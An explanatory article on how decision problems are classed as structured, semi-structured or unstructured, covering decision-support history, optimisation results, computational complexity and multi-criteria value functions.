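# Structured, semi-structured and unstructured decision problems

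## The three classes of decision problem

A decision problem is a choice among options, judged by their consequences and what the decision maker values. Researchers in management, computing and medicine sort such problems into three classes. A structured problem has one best answer that a procedure can find. A semi-structured problem has several defensible answers, and only the decision maker's preferences can rank them. An unstructured problem has no answer that everyone concerned would accept. Since the 1970s, people have used these classes to determine how much of a decision to leave to a computer.

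Someone looking for a flat to rent faces a semi-structured problem, which has the same parts as every decision problem. The options are the flats on the market. Each option leads to outcomes, such as a certain rent, journey time to work and amount of space. The renter compares the flats on these three criteria. A constraint rules out options whatever their other merits, so a renter who can pay at most 1,200 euros a month drops every flat that is more expensive. Preferences determine how much extra rent the renter would pay to save ten minutes of travel. Two sensible people could choose differently between a flat at 900 euros with a fifty-minute journey and one at 1,150 euros with a fifteen-minute journey.

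Finding the quickest route from home to work, on a map with fixed travel times, is a structured problem because only one criterion counts and a route planner can work out the answer. Deciding whether a father should stay in his own house or move to a care home is an unstructured problem for his three children. One cares most about his safety, another about his independence, and the father may want something else. More facts about care homes will not make them agree on what matters.

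### Simon's phases and the older definition

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon drew the original distinction, between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions, in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Simon called a decision programmed to the extent that it is routine and an organisation has a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to work it out anew each time. Nonprogrammed decisions are novel, unstructured and consequential. Simon gave three reasons why a ready method might be missing: the problem has not arisen before, its nature is elusive or complex, or it is so important that "it deserves a custom-tailored treatment". The last reason differs from the others because a firm could have a good procedure and still choose not to rely on it when the stakes are high. Simon regarded the two types as ends of a continuum.

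Simon also split decision making into three phases. In the intelligence phase (the word has its military sense), people search their surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. In the design phase they invent, develop and analyse possible courses of action, and in the choice phase they select one. The phases usually come in this order, but each can contain whole decisions of its own, and people may return to an earlier phase. A renter who starts to list flats may discover that the real problem is the job they commute to, and go back to the intelligence phase.

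Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, built the three classes from these two ideas. Writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after firms had spent fifteen years buying computers in large numbers, they complained that the machines had done little to change how managers decide. They replaced "programmed" and "nonprogrammed" with "structured" and "unstructured", which they thought referred less to computers and more to the character of the problem. They defined a problem as fully structured when someone can specify algorithms or decision rules for all three phases, semi-structured when one or two of the phases are unstructured, and unstructured when all three are.

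Their example of a fully structured problem is stock control in a simple case, where a firm knows its demand, its delivery times and its costs with fair accuracy. The standard method is the economic order quantity formula. Suppose that a shop sells D units of an item a year, that each order costs K to place, and that holding one unit in stock for a year costs h. If the shop orders Q units at a time, it places D/Q orders a year and holds Q/2 units on average, so its yearly cost is

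KD/Q + hQ/2.

This cost is lowest when Q = √(2KD/h). With sales of 1,200 units a year, 50 euros per order and 3 euros per unit held for a year, the best order is 200 units, at a cost of 600 euros a year. Orders of 100 or 400 units each cost 750 euros a year. If delivery takes half a month, the shop sells 50 units while it waits, so it should reorder when stock falls to 50. The falling stock level covers the intelligence phase, the formula covers design, and the choice follows automatically. Gorry and Scott Morton recalled that this decision used to depend on the skill of well-paid middle managers, and judged that for standard items the formula now did better on average than most people. They expected more decisions to become structured in this way as understanding grew.

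For semi-structured problems, they proposed dividing the work between a person and a computer. If the problem is hard to spot but a solution is fairly easy to design and choose, the two can look for the problem together and the computer can do the rest. If all three phases are unstructured, the computer can offer only access to data and useful ways of displaying it.

### The grid of structure and management level

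Gorry and Scott Morton then formed a grid by combining the degree of structure with a classification of managerial work by Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School. Anthony (1965) had divided this work into operational control, which ensures that specific tasks get done; management control, which ensures that the organisation uses its resources well; and strategic planning, which sets the organisation's objectives. The table gives one of Gorry and Scott Morton's examples for each cell in the structured and unstructured rows; semi-structured decisions fall between these rows.

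| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Reordering stock | Short-term forecasting | Locating a factory |
| **Unstructured** | Scheduling jobs in a workshop | Preparing a budget | Mergers and acquisitions |

The grid separates a decision's rank from its structure. Choosing a factory site is a strategic decision, yet costs and distances largely determine the answer, and a model can often find it. Scheduling jobs in a workshop is everyday work, but Gorry and Scott Morton classed it as unstructured because no good model of it existed. They did think that most of the important decisions senior managers make are unstructured. Firms had devoted nearly all their computing effort to structured operational control, and they wanted some of that effort moved to other decisions. Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992), in *A Review and Critique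 of DSS*, credit Gorry and Scott Morton's article with defining the term "decision support system" as software that extends a manager's abilities without replacing the manager.

Direct tests of the framework are scarce. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, examined the claim that strategic planners need broad, aggregate information, much of it from outside the firm, while operational control relies on detailed, accurate internal figures. The study found firm support for such differences between types of system. However, how well the students distinguished the attributes of information also depended on how the experimenters presented the material and on the students' field dependency, a psychological measure of how much an object's surroundings affect a person's perception of it. The support is therefore partial, and it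 concerns the information that goes with each kind of decision, not whether two managers would put the same decision in the same class.

### The newer definition, by number of solutions

Other writers defined the classes by the parts of the problem instead of by phases. Konsynski and colleagues describe a view from decision theory in which a situation is unstructured to the extent that its objectives are unclear or in conflict, its possible actions are hard to determine, and the effects of those actions are uncertain. Phillips-Wren, in *Intelligent Systems to Support Human Decision Making*, calls a problem structured if it is routine and a standard model can solve it. An unstructured problem has no agreed criteria or solution and depends on the decision maker's preferences. Between these is a wide range of problems where people agree on some of the parameters but a decision still needs human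 input.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, credit the three classes to a 2013 chapter by Phillips-Wren and state them as a count of solutions:

- A structured task is well defined and has a single optimal solution, which someone can in principle find.
- A semi-structured problem has multiple viable solutions, each with advantages and drawbacks on predefined criteria. Ranking them takes analytical methods, which may include AI, together with the decision maker's input.
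- An unstructured challenge has no universally accepted solution, because the answer depends on individual preferences.

Preferences appear in two of these three descriptions, which blurs the border between semi-structured and unstructured problems. Phillips-Wren's wording helps distinguish them. The renter has settled on rent, journey time and space, and needs preferences only to weigh them against each other, whereas the siblings have not settled what to weigh. The word "single" is also slightly too strict, since two routes to work may tie for quickest. The problem is still structured, because both routes are equally good by the agreed criterion.

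The older and newer definitions often put a problem in the same class. Stock control, for example, is structured under both. But they can also put a problem in different classes, because the class depends on whether anyone has a procedure for the problem under the older definition and on how many solutions it has under the newer one.

Suppose a workshop manager must schedule ten jobs that each pass through five machines. The manager knows how long every step takes and wants only to finish everything as early as possible. Each machine can take the ten jobs in 10! (3,628,800) different orders, so there are at most (10!)⁵ combinations, or about 6 × 10³². That is far too many to try one by one, but the number is finite, so some workable schedule finishes earliest and the problem is structured under the newer definition. Gorry and Scott Morton, however, called it unstructured because nobody had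 a good method for finding that schedule.

The opposite case is just as common. A city might allot public housing by points, with so many for overcrowding and so many for each year on the waiting list. Clerks apply the rules the same way every time, so the decision is programmed in Simon's sense. Residents may still disagree about how many points overcrowding deserves, in which case no allocation would be acceptable to all of them. Averweg (2008), in *Decision Support Systems and Decision-Making Processes*, avoids the conflict by combining both conditions in one definition, which requires that all three phases are structured and that the procedures for obtaining the best solution are known. Under this definition, neither the workshop nor the housing list is structured, though for different reasons.

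The definition matters when people use the classes to decide what to automate. If "structured" means that someone has a complete procedure for solving the problem, the advice to automate structured problems is nearly a truism, because a complete procedure is what a computer needs. If it means that a single best solution exists, the advice is a substantive claim that could be wrong.

### Three roles for a machine

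Sokol and colleagues distinguish three roles that a machine can take in a decision. In autonomy, the most independent role, the machine carries out a task without direct human input, and people either treat its output as one piece of information in a larger process or only monitor its decisions. In assistance, or "human-in-the-loop", the machine summarises data or makes forecasts and offers a clue, a diagnosis or a recommendation, which a person reviews and accepts or rejects. In augmentation, or "machine-in-the-loop", a person does the task and the machine supports their thinking, for instance by laying out a range of choices with the good and bad consequences of each. For the renter, an autonomous app would reserve a flat, an assistive app would name one flat as the best match, and an augmenting app would plot rent against journey time for every flat within budget.

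The authors want people to choose among the three roles separately for each activity within a decision, rather than match one role to each class of problem. These activities are gathering data, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Doctors already work this way with laboratory tests and magnetic resonance scanners. They rely on the results without knowing the chemistry or physics in detail, because manufacturers, regulators and trained staff are responsible for the instruments, but they make the diagnosis themselves.

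A computer's role in a decision can also depend on what people want. Sokol and colleagues consider augmentation suitable for tasks whose automation is "undesired or infeasible". Ginzberg and Stohr made almost the same distinction in 1982 in *Decision Support Systems*, reserving decision support for situations where full automation is either not possible or not desirable. Whether full automation is possible depends on procedures and solutions, but its desirability depends on things that none of the definitions of structure mention, such as who should answer for a mistake.

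### The claim that algorithms need structure and stability

Sokol and colleagues argue that automation requires that the task be structured and that the stable-world principle hold. That principle, for which they draw on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer among others, requires an environment that is predictable from what can be observed and does not change unexpectedly. The two conditions are independent. A route planner that relies on last month's travel times works on an ordinary day but fails when a bridge closes, even though the task is still structured, because the commuter still wants the quickest way to work and one still exists.

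In its strongest form, their argument is that an algorithm should decide, or recommend one option as best, only where the problem is structured and its environment stable. The main reason is that where several solutions are viable, there is no single optimum, and a model that recommends one as best has ranked the criteria for the user. Sokol and colleagues add that a confident recommendation can discourage people from looking for alternatives that might be better in the long run, and that models which optimise for past outcomes can hold back new knowledge. They point out that evidence-based medicine offers guidelines instead of rigid rules, because no rule can anticipate the circumstances of every patient.

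Their position is less strict than the rule. They write that semi-structured clinical tasks "may not be amenable" to end-to-end modelling, and the role they call assistance leaves room for recommendations that a person can reject. They also grant that in a stable world, large data sets and advanced learning algorithms perform extremely well on both structured and semi-structured problems. If that is right, performance depends more on the stability of the world than on the structure of the problem.

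The condition of stability is less restrictive than it looks. Sokol and colleagues report that for tasks in an open, changing world, such as predicting heart attacks, simple transparent models or rules of thumb can match or beat complex data-driven systems. A simple model is still an algorithm, so an unstable environment may be a reason to prefer a simple formula to a complex one, but not to do without formulas. Their article is an argument that uses the treatment of sepsis as a case study. It contains no new data, so support for the rule has to come from elsewhere.

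## Mathematical results on when a single best solution exists

Under the newer definition, a problem is structured if it has a best solution, that solution is unique, and somebody can find it, in practice within a reasonable time. Mathematicians treat these conditions separately because a problem can meet one and fail another. All three require a set of allowed options and an objective function, which gives each option a number that the decision maker wants to be as large or as small as possible. If people compare options on several criteria but have not agreed how to combine them, they do not yet have an objective function, so the optimum is undefined.

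### Existence

If there are finitely many options, a best one always exists, because someone could compare them one after another and keep the best so far. This covers the workshop with ten jobs, and also the flats on the market once the renter has reduced each flat to one score.

Prices, doses and lengths can vary continuously, so there may be infinitely many options. The extreme value theorem is then the usual guarantee that a best option exists. By this theorem, a continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set reaches a largest and a smallest value. A function is continuous if it has no jumps. A set is bounded if it fits inside a finite box, and closed if it contains its edges.

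Without these conditions, there may be no best solution. Suppose that the top bid for a painting is 100 euros, that any higher bid wins, and that bidders may name any fraction of a euro. There is no cheapest winning bid, because for every bid above 100 euros there is a lower one that still wins. The set of winning bids is not closed, because 100, its lower boundary, is a losing bid. A jump in cost can have the same effect. Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery on orders up to 100 euros and nothing above that, and a customer has to order goods worth between 98 and 150 euros. An order of 98 euros costs 103 in total, while an order just above 100 costs just above 100. No order is the cheapest, although the range from 98 to 150 is closed and bounded.

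Both problems disappear if prices are in whole cents, because 100.01 is then the best answer in each case. Most failures of existence in practical problems are similar faults in the formal description, which can be fixed by choosing a sensible unit or adding a missing limit. Whether a best solution exists therefore does little to distinguish structured problems from semi-structured and unstructured ones. Once people have settled on an objective function and a finite list of options, a best option exists even if the objective is a poor one. If the three siblings scored care homes by monthly fee alone, some home would be cheapest, but they would disagree as much as before.

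### Uniqueness and ties

The standard guarantee of uniqueness uses convexity. A set of options is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. A cost function f is strictly convex if, for any two different options a and b and any number t between 0 and 1,

f(ta + (1 − t)b) < t f(a) + (1 − t) f(b).

Strict convexity means that the cost of a mixture of two different options is always less than the same mixture of their costs. Suppose two different options, a and b, both had the lowest cost, m. The option halfway between them is also allowed, because the set is convex, and its cost is less than ½m + ½m = m. This contradicts the assumption that m was the lowest cost, so a strictly convex cost over a convex set has at most one minimum. It may have none, as with the cost 1/x over all positive numbers x, which is strictly convex but keeps falling toward zero as x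 grows without reaching it.

Linear objectives are not strictly convex, and they can produce ties. Suppose a council has ten hours of street cleaning a week to divide between two districts and counts every hour as equally valuable. If x hours go to the north and y to the south, the council maximises x + y subject to x + y ≤ 10 and x, y ≥ 0. The allowed options form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The maximum is 10, and every point on the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10) reaches it. Giving each district five hours is optimal, and so is giving all ten to one district.

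The council's software determines which of these solutions the council sees. The simplex method, a common procedure for linear problems, moves from corner to corner of the allowed set until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it would give ten hours to one district and none to the other. An even split scores equally well on the council's objective, and residents of the district with no hours would have good reason to object. The council can get the even split without a worse score by adding a second rule, for example that the district with fewer hours should have as many as possible. But it will only think of doing so if it knows that the reported solution is not the only optimal one.

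### Near-ties in stock ordering

The economic order quantity formula has a unique optimum, yet many other answers are almost as good. For a shop with D = 1,000, K = $50 and h = $4, the yearly cost in dollars of ordering Q units at a time is

C(Q) = 50,000/Q + 2Q.

Orders below 50 units would cost more than $1,000 a year in order fees alone, and orders above 500 units would cost more than $1,000 in storage alone. Ordering 200 units costs only $650, so the shop can ignore everything outside the range from 50 to 500. That range is closed and bounded, and the extreme value theorem guarantees a minimum in it. The second derivative of the cost, 100,000/Q³, is positive, so the cost is strictly convex and the minimum is unique. Setting the first derivative, 2 − 50,000/Q², to zero gives

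Q* = √(2DK/h) = √25,000 ≈ 158 units,

at a cost of about $632 a year.

| Units per order | Orders a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $700 |
| 125 | 8 | $650 |
| 158 | 6.3 | $632 |
| 200 | 5 | $650 |
| 250 | 4 | $700 |

An order of 200 units is 26% larger than the optimum but costs under 3% more. The general rule is C(Q)/C(Q*) = ½(Q/Q* + Q*/Q), so ordering too much by some factor costs as much as ordering too little by the same factor, and small departures from the optimum add little to the cost. Errors in the inputs also add little, for the same reason. A shop that wrongly believed that storage cost $5 a unit would order 141 units at a time and pay about $636.

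A manager who prefers five deliveries a year to six or seven, because unpacking disrupts the shop, can therefore have them for about $18 more than the minimum. An algorithm can safely place the orders, but reporting that "anything from 125 to 200 costs within $18 of the minimum" is more useful than reporting that "the optimal order is 158", because only the range shows how much room the manager has for considerations that the formula omits.

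### Equally good predictive models

Predictive models that score almost equally well do not always lead to almost equal results, as options in stock ordering do. To fit a model, an analyst searches a large set of formulas for the one that makes the smallest error on past cases. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that many different formulas often come very close to the minimum. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. An analyst choosing five of thirty variables to predict an outcome has 142,506 possible sets. Several may fit within 1% of the best, and each would suggest a different account of what drives the outcome.

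Models with the same accuracy can also recommend different actions for the same person. Suppose that two models each predict, for 1,000 patients, whether a treatment will work, and that each is wrong about 100 of them. The models disagree about a patient exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of patients about whom both are wrong, they disagree on a share

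e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

of all patients. If both models fail on the same 100 patients, they never disagree. If their errors do not overlap at all, they disagree about 200 patients, or one in five, although both are 90% accurate.

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured such disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). One of their data sets, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, recorded whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended. On this data, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best model whose predictions differed from the best model's for over 17% of people. Across all the models within that 1%, the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen.

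A gap of 1% may be smaller than the chance variation between samples of defendants. If so, a fresh sample could easily put a different model first. Finding the most accurate model on a given data set is a structured problem, but solving it does not make the decision about a particular defendant structured, because another model with almost the same accuracy may recommend the opposite. Developers can choose among near-equal models on other grounds, such as simplicity, or flag the people about whom the models disagree and leave those cases to a human. Averages hide how this differs from stock ordering, where picking a near-tie costs the shop $18. Here, the choice between near-equal models may determine whether a defendant is detained or released.

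### Risk and expected utility

In the stock example the shop knew its demand. Often an option's result depends on something nobody knows yet, so there may be no option that is best in every case. Suppose a concert organiser can book a park, which brings in $10,000 if the evening is dry and $900 if it rains, or a hall, which brings in $6,400 either way. The park is better in dry weather and the hall is better in rain, so there is no best choice until the organiser has some way to weigh the two cases.

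Expected utility supplies one. The organiser gives each outcome a utility, a number that expresses how much they value it, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … .

The option with the highest total is best. Suppose the probability of a dry evening is 65%. If the organiser values money in proportion to its amount, the park is worth 0.65 × 10,000 + 0.35 × 900 = 6,815, which beats the hall's 6,400. If the organiser is cautious and each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the square root of the amount might serve as the utility. The park then scores 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 30 = 75.5, and the hall scores 80. The two organisers agree on the facts and the forecast, and each has a single best option, but they should choose different venues. The cautious organiser should choose the park only if the chance of a dry evening is above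 about 71%, while the other should choose it above about 60%.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s why a person might choose in this way. They started from four conditions on preferences between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons do not run in a circle. If the first of three gambles is better than the second and the second is better than the third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not change which of the two the person prefers. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility for some set of utilities. Those utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero point and unit, neither of which affects the ranking of options.

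Maximising expected utility therefore gives a best option when the list of options is finite, the probabilities are known and the utilities are given, although two options may tie. The utilities come from the decision maker, so a ticketing firm's software could calculate the best venue for each organiser, but recommending the park or the hall to both would require a judgement about how much risk they ought to accept. If nobody knows the chance of rain, the software cannot calculate expected utility.

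### The shortest tour and NP-hardness

A best solution may exist but take too long to find. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. The number of tours is finite, so a shortest one exists. With 20 cities there are 19!/2 tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, counting a tour and its reverse as one. A computer that checked a billion tours every second would need almost two years to check them all.

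Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much better method in 1962. They noticed that the best way to finish a trip depends on which cities the traveller has already visited and where the traveller is now, but not on the order of the earlier visits. For each set S of visited cities and each last city v in it, the computer therefore needs to store only L(S, v), the length of the shortest path from the start through all of S that ends at v. It builds these numbers up from smaller sets:

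L(S, v) = the smallest value of L(S without v, u) + d(u, v), over all other cities u in S,

where d(u, v) is the distance from u to v. The number of steps falls from about n! to about n²2ⁿ. For 20 cities that is some 420 million steps, less than a second's work for the same computer. For 60 cities, however, it is about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take 130,000 years. Each further city roughly doubles the time. After more than sixty years, nobody knows an ordinary algorithm for arbitrary distances whose time grows as cⁿ with c below 2, according to Miyamoto (2026), in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More*. Miyamoto's own algorithm, for a quantum computer, lowers c from about 1.73 to 1.71, so the time still grows exponentially.

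Computer scientists explain this lack of progress by the fact that finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. The class NP contains those for which a yes answer is easy to check given the evidence. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the distances in a proposed tour. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP.

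The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives other examples in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have efficient algorithms or none does. Nobody has proved which is true, a question known as P versus NP. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

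Scheduling the workshop from Gorry and Scott Morton's grid is NP-hard too. The theory of NP-hardness dates from the early 1970s, when they were writing, and it suggests that more study alone would not have supplied the missing method. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and particular cases can be much easier. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points for a chip-making problem and proved that no shorter one exists. Fortnow similarly notes that P and NP could differ even if existing software works well on the problems people care about, or they could be equal through an algorithm too slow to use. A proof that a type of problem is NP-hard is therefore a reason to expect difficulty with large or awkward cases, but not a reason to stop using computers for the problem.

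### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not specify how slow the best algorithm has to be. For that, researchers relied on a stronger assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", with at most three variables in each. Solving it means determining whether some assignment meets every condition. Trying all assignments takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that needs about 1.618ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

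OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time whose main factor is 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

The ratio of this exponent to n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c. A stronger version of the hypothesis would have implied ETH, so it is also false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

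Many theorems had the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm for this problem can be faster than a certain limit". Those theorems no longer support their limits, but the limits may still be correct. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recover many of them from a weaker hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and the new algorithms do not contradict, though the limits it gives are slightly lower. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, ETH had ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis rules out exponents that grow as n to any fixed power below 0.5, such as n^0.49.

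Some problems, such as vertex cover, do gain faster algorithms. An example of vertex cover is finding the fewest junctions where a city could put cameras so that every street has a camera on at least one end. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the problems that translate into 3-SAT without too many extra variables. The paper reports no speedup for several related problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network. A natural way to express connection in 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithm to keep its advantage.

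A faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help find the shortest tour, for a similar reason. One obvious translation into 3-SAT uses a variable for every pair of a city and a position in the tour, so n cities need n² variables. Even a faster 3-SAT algorithm then takes longer than the 1962 method. Fortnow confirms that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still need about 2ⁿ steps. He adds that faster algorithms of this kind for all of NP would require a far larger improvement on 3-SAT. Whether P equals NP also remains open.

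The refutation has made no practical difference so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

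### Tours that are provably close to the shortest

Someone who cannot find the shortest tour may settle for one that is certainly not much longer. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and, independently, Anatoliy Serdyukov found an efficient algorithm for this. It works when distances are symmetric and going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third, and its tour is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. The algorithm has three steps:

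1. Connect all the cities with the shortest possible network of roads. This network is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from that tour also leaves a network that connects every city.
2. Find the cities where an odd number of these roads meet, and join them in pairs by the shortest possible extra roads. The extra roads are at most half as long as the shortest tour. To see this, take the shortest tour and skip all the other cities. The legs that remain form two alternate ways of pairing up the odd cities, and the shorter of these is at most half the total.
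3. An even number of roads now meets at every city, so a traveller can go along each road exactly once and return to the start. Skipping cities already visited turns this trip into a tour and never makes it longer.

The guarantee has barely improved since. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, report that the best factor for this type of problem is 3/2 minus about 10⁻³⁴. They also report that guaranteeing a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the shortest, or about 0.8%, is itself NP-hard. For the special case in which the distance between two places is the number of links between them in a network, they lower the best factor from 1.4 to about 1.39, the first improvement in fourteen years.

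These factors describe the worst case, and a dispatcher can often get a much stronger guarantee for a particular map. A relaxed version of the problem allows fractions of a road and requires only that at least two units of road connect every group of cities to the rest. Every real tour meets this requirement, so the relaxed minimum can never exceed the length of the shortest tour, and efficient algorithms can compute it. If the relaxed minimum is 970 kilometres and the dispatcher has a tour of 1,000 kilometres, no other tour can save more than 3%, which may easily matter less than traffic. The dispatcher can let the computer choose the route without knowing whether it is the best one, because the computer can show how little a better one would save.

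## Ranking several viable solutions by the decision maker's preferences

A dispatcher who wants the shortest route has one objective function. Someone buying a house usually cares about several things and has no ready rule for combining them into one number. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, works through an example of this choice with five houses.

| House | Price | Zone (A is most central) | Character | Size (sq ft) |
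|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £220,000 | A | Yes | 600 |
| 2 | £180,000 | B | Yes | 600 |
| 3 | £130,000 | C | No | 700 |
| 4 | £120,000 | C | No | 500 |
| 5 | £180,000 | B | No | 600 |

### Dominated and Pareto-efficient options

Part of the ranking requires knowing only which direction the buyer prefers on each criterion. House 5 has the same price, zone and size as House 2 but lacks character. House 2 therefore dominates House 5, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A buyer who wants a single house can drop House 5 without deciding how much character is worth, though House 5 becomes a candidate again if someone else buys House 2. The other four houses are Pareto-efficient, meaning no house on the list dominates them.

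A computer can find and display the Pareto-efficient options, but there may be many of them. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 4,938 final exam schedules for a university, none of which dominated another. Each schedule was a different trade-off between clashes, consecutive exams and how late students finish.

Without preferences, analysis cannot narrow the Pareto-efficient options any further, because any of them could be the best one for somebody. For any such option, X, there could be a buyer who judges each alternative by the criterion on which it falls furthest short of X. Every alternative whose scores differ from X's falls short on at least one criterion, so this buyer prefers X. The buyer would be unusual, but no fact about the houses shows that such preferences are mistaken.

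### Three flats and two rules

Suppose that a renter has scored three flats from 0 to 100 for affordability and for the journey to work.

| Flat | Affordability | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 55 |
| C | 30 | 90 |

All three are Pareto-efficient. The most common way to rank them is a weighted sum. If affordability has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the journey has weight 1 − w, the totals are

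A: 30 + 60w,  B: 55,  C: 90 − 60w.

The totals for flats A and C always add up to 120, so the higher of the two is at least 60. Flat A has the highest total if w is above ½, and flat C does if w is below ½. Flat B never has the highest total, but a renter who ranks the flats by their worst score chooses it, because its worst score is 55 and the others' is 30.

A weighted sum sets no limit on how far a short journey can make up for a high rent, while the worst-score rule does not let it make up for the rent at all. We cannot tell from the scores which rule is right, so choosing a method is itself a value judgement. A software designer has often made that judgement before the renter states any weights.

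A weighted sum is also reliable only if the scale of the scores reflects how much the renter values each point. If each extra point is worth less to the renter than the one before, the renter might add the logarithms of the scores. With equal weights, this ranks the flats by the product of their two scores, which is 2,700 for A and C and 3,025 for B, so B ranks first.

### Additive value functions

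Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard theory of such sums in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An additive value function gives each option a the total

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … ,

where v₁(a) is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on. Morton describes how an analyst can obtain these numbers from a house buyer:

1. On each criterion, give the worst level on the list 0 points and the best level 100.
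2. Score the levels in between by comparing improvements. A price scores 50 if coming down to it from £220,000 is worth as much to the buyer as going on from there to £120,000. Morton's buyer puts this price at £180,000, so the first £40,000 of savings matters as much as the next £60,000.
3. Weight the criteria by comparing whole swings from worst to best. The buyer imagines a house with the worst level of everything and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one criterion to its best level. Morton's buyer would improve the price first, which gives it a weight of 1. The buyer values the swing in zone 0.85 times as much, the swing in size 0.50 times and the swing in character 0.30 times.
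4. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

| House | Price (× 1.00) | Zone (× 0.85) | Character (× 0.30) | Size (× 0.50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 148.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 67 | 173 |
| 3 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 145 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

House 2 wins as a good all-rounder. Unlike flat B, it is strong enough on every criterion for a weighted sum to select it.

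The weights are rates of exchange between swings. Morton considers the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" badly formed because it does not specify how much money or how many lives. An analyst can check a weight by offering a trade. Suppose the buyer prefers a small house at £120,000 to a large one at £220,000. The analyst raises the price of the small house until the buyer likes both options equally. If that happens at £180,000, the swing in size is worth 50 points of price, and its weight is 0.5.

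Because weights measure swings, they have to change when the list changes. If the largest house had 600 square feet instead of 700, the swing in size would be worth about two thirds as much, and the weight on size should fall from 0.50 to about 0.33. Keeping the old weight would give size more influence than the buyer wanted.

### The independence condition

Adding scores makes sense only if the value of an improvement on one criterion does not depend on the levels of the others. For three or more criteria, Keeney and Raiffa use mutual preferential independence, which requires that the decision maker's preferences among levels of any group of criteria stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the rest. Together with some technical assumptions, this condition guarantees that an additive value function exists.

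With only two criteria, that condition requires little more than that a cheaper house is always better and a bigger house is always better. Morton therefore explains a stronger one, the Reidemeister condition. Suppose that a buyer would accept a price rise from £150,000 to at most £160,000 to go from 500 to 550 square feet, and the same rise at most to go from 600 to 660. Suppose also that the buyer would accept a rise from £205,000 to at most £212,000 to go from 500 to 550. The condition requires that £205,000 to £212,000 is also the largest rise the buyer would accept to go from 600 to 660. Anyone with an additive value function meets the condition, because each gain in size adds as many points as either price rise takes away.

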